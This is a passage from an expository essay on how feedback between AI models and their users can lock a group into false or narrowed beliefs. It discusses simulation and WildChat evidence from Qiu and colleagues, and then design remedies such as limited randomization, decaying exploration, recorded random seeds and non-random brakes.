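If this value is below 1, new observations keep their influence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group never corrects its early errors. In simulations with the value set to 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false number.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, assuming that the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it averaged people's beliefs instead, λ_1 would be 1/(N − 1) and lock-in would require λ_2 above 1, so people would have to trust the AI's evidence more than their own. The false number may also be very close to the truth. By a rough calculation for 100 people and a value of 1.1, the permanent error is about 2% of the typical error in a single observation, because the errors in many early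 observations average out. Errors that people share would not average out, but they would also mislead a group without a feedback loop.

Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano hold opinions on four controversial topics and repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy that summarized the group's opinions. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people because the instructions specified how much the copies should trust the authority, no new facts entered the discussion, and copies of one model often settle into a fixed end state anyway.

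Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, which fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Three dates are very few, and something else may have changed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomized trials.

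Raising the sampling temperature would not fix the loop in the mathematical model, because noisier replies would still contain people's own evidence and people would still count it twice. Lowering people's trust in the AI, or keeping the beliefs it had influenced out of its training data, would help more.

### Designs that keep more of both

A system can stay mostly repeatable if it limits randomness to a small, separate share of its choices. Suppose the recipe site has 10,000 visits a day and picks the top recipe at random on 1% of them. If it ranks recipes only by their click rates on those visits, clicks on the other 99% can't feed back into the ranking. Each recipe gets 50 random visits a day, so the site needs about eight days to tell a 60% click rate from a 50% one reliably. The same 1% would do little to prevent lock-in if the site kept ranking by total clicks. Consent remains a problem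 when the random choices affect people's loans or liberty.

Randomness that shrinks over time makes a system more repeatable as it learns. It has to shrink slowly enough that the system keeps trying every option, as in the bandit schedules. Even then, it works better when tastes are stable than when they change, because the system would take a very long time to retry a recipe that becomes popular after ten years.

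Recording the random seed makes past choices repeatable at any temperature, as long as the arithmetic is repeatable too. *There Is No Neutral Harness* lists the seed for each of the seven randomized steps in its experiments. With the seed recorded, an auditor can rerun a lottery to check that nobody tampered with it, although two identical applicants may still get different results. If employers all used the same model and shared a seed, the lottery would reject the same people everywhere, much as shared seeds made unrelated texts alike in Liu and Han's experiments. Each employer can avoid this by computing the seed from the applicant's identity and its own secret key. Someone who reapplies to the same employer with the same record then gets the same answer, but has a fresh chance elsewhere.

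Some brakes need no randomness. A lender can approve every tenth applicant below the cut-off, a recommender can limit how often it repeats an item, and an upper confidence bound rule keeps returning to neglected options. These rules are repeatable and can make long-run outcomes easier to predict, but people can exploit them. An applicant who learns that the lender approves every tenth person can try to be the tenth, which a lottery with a secret seed would prevent.
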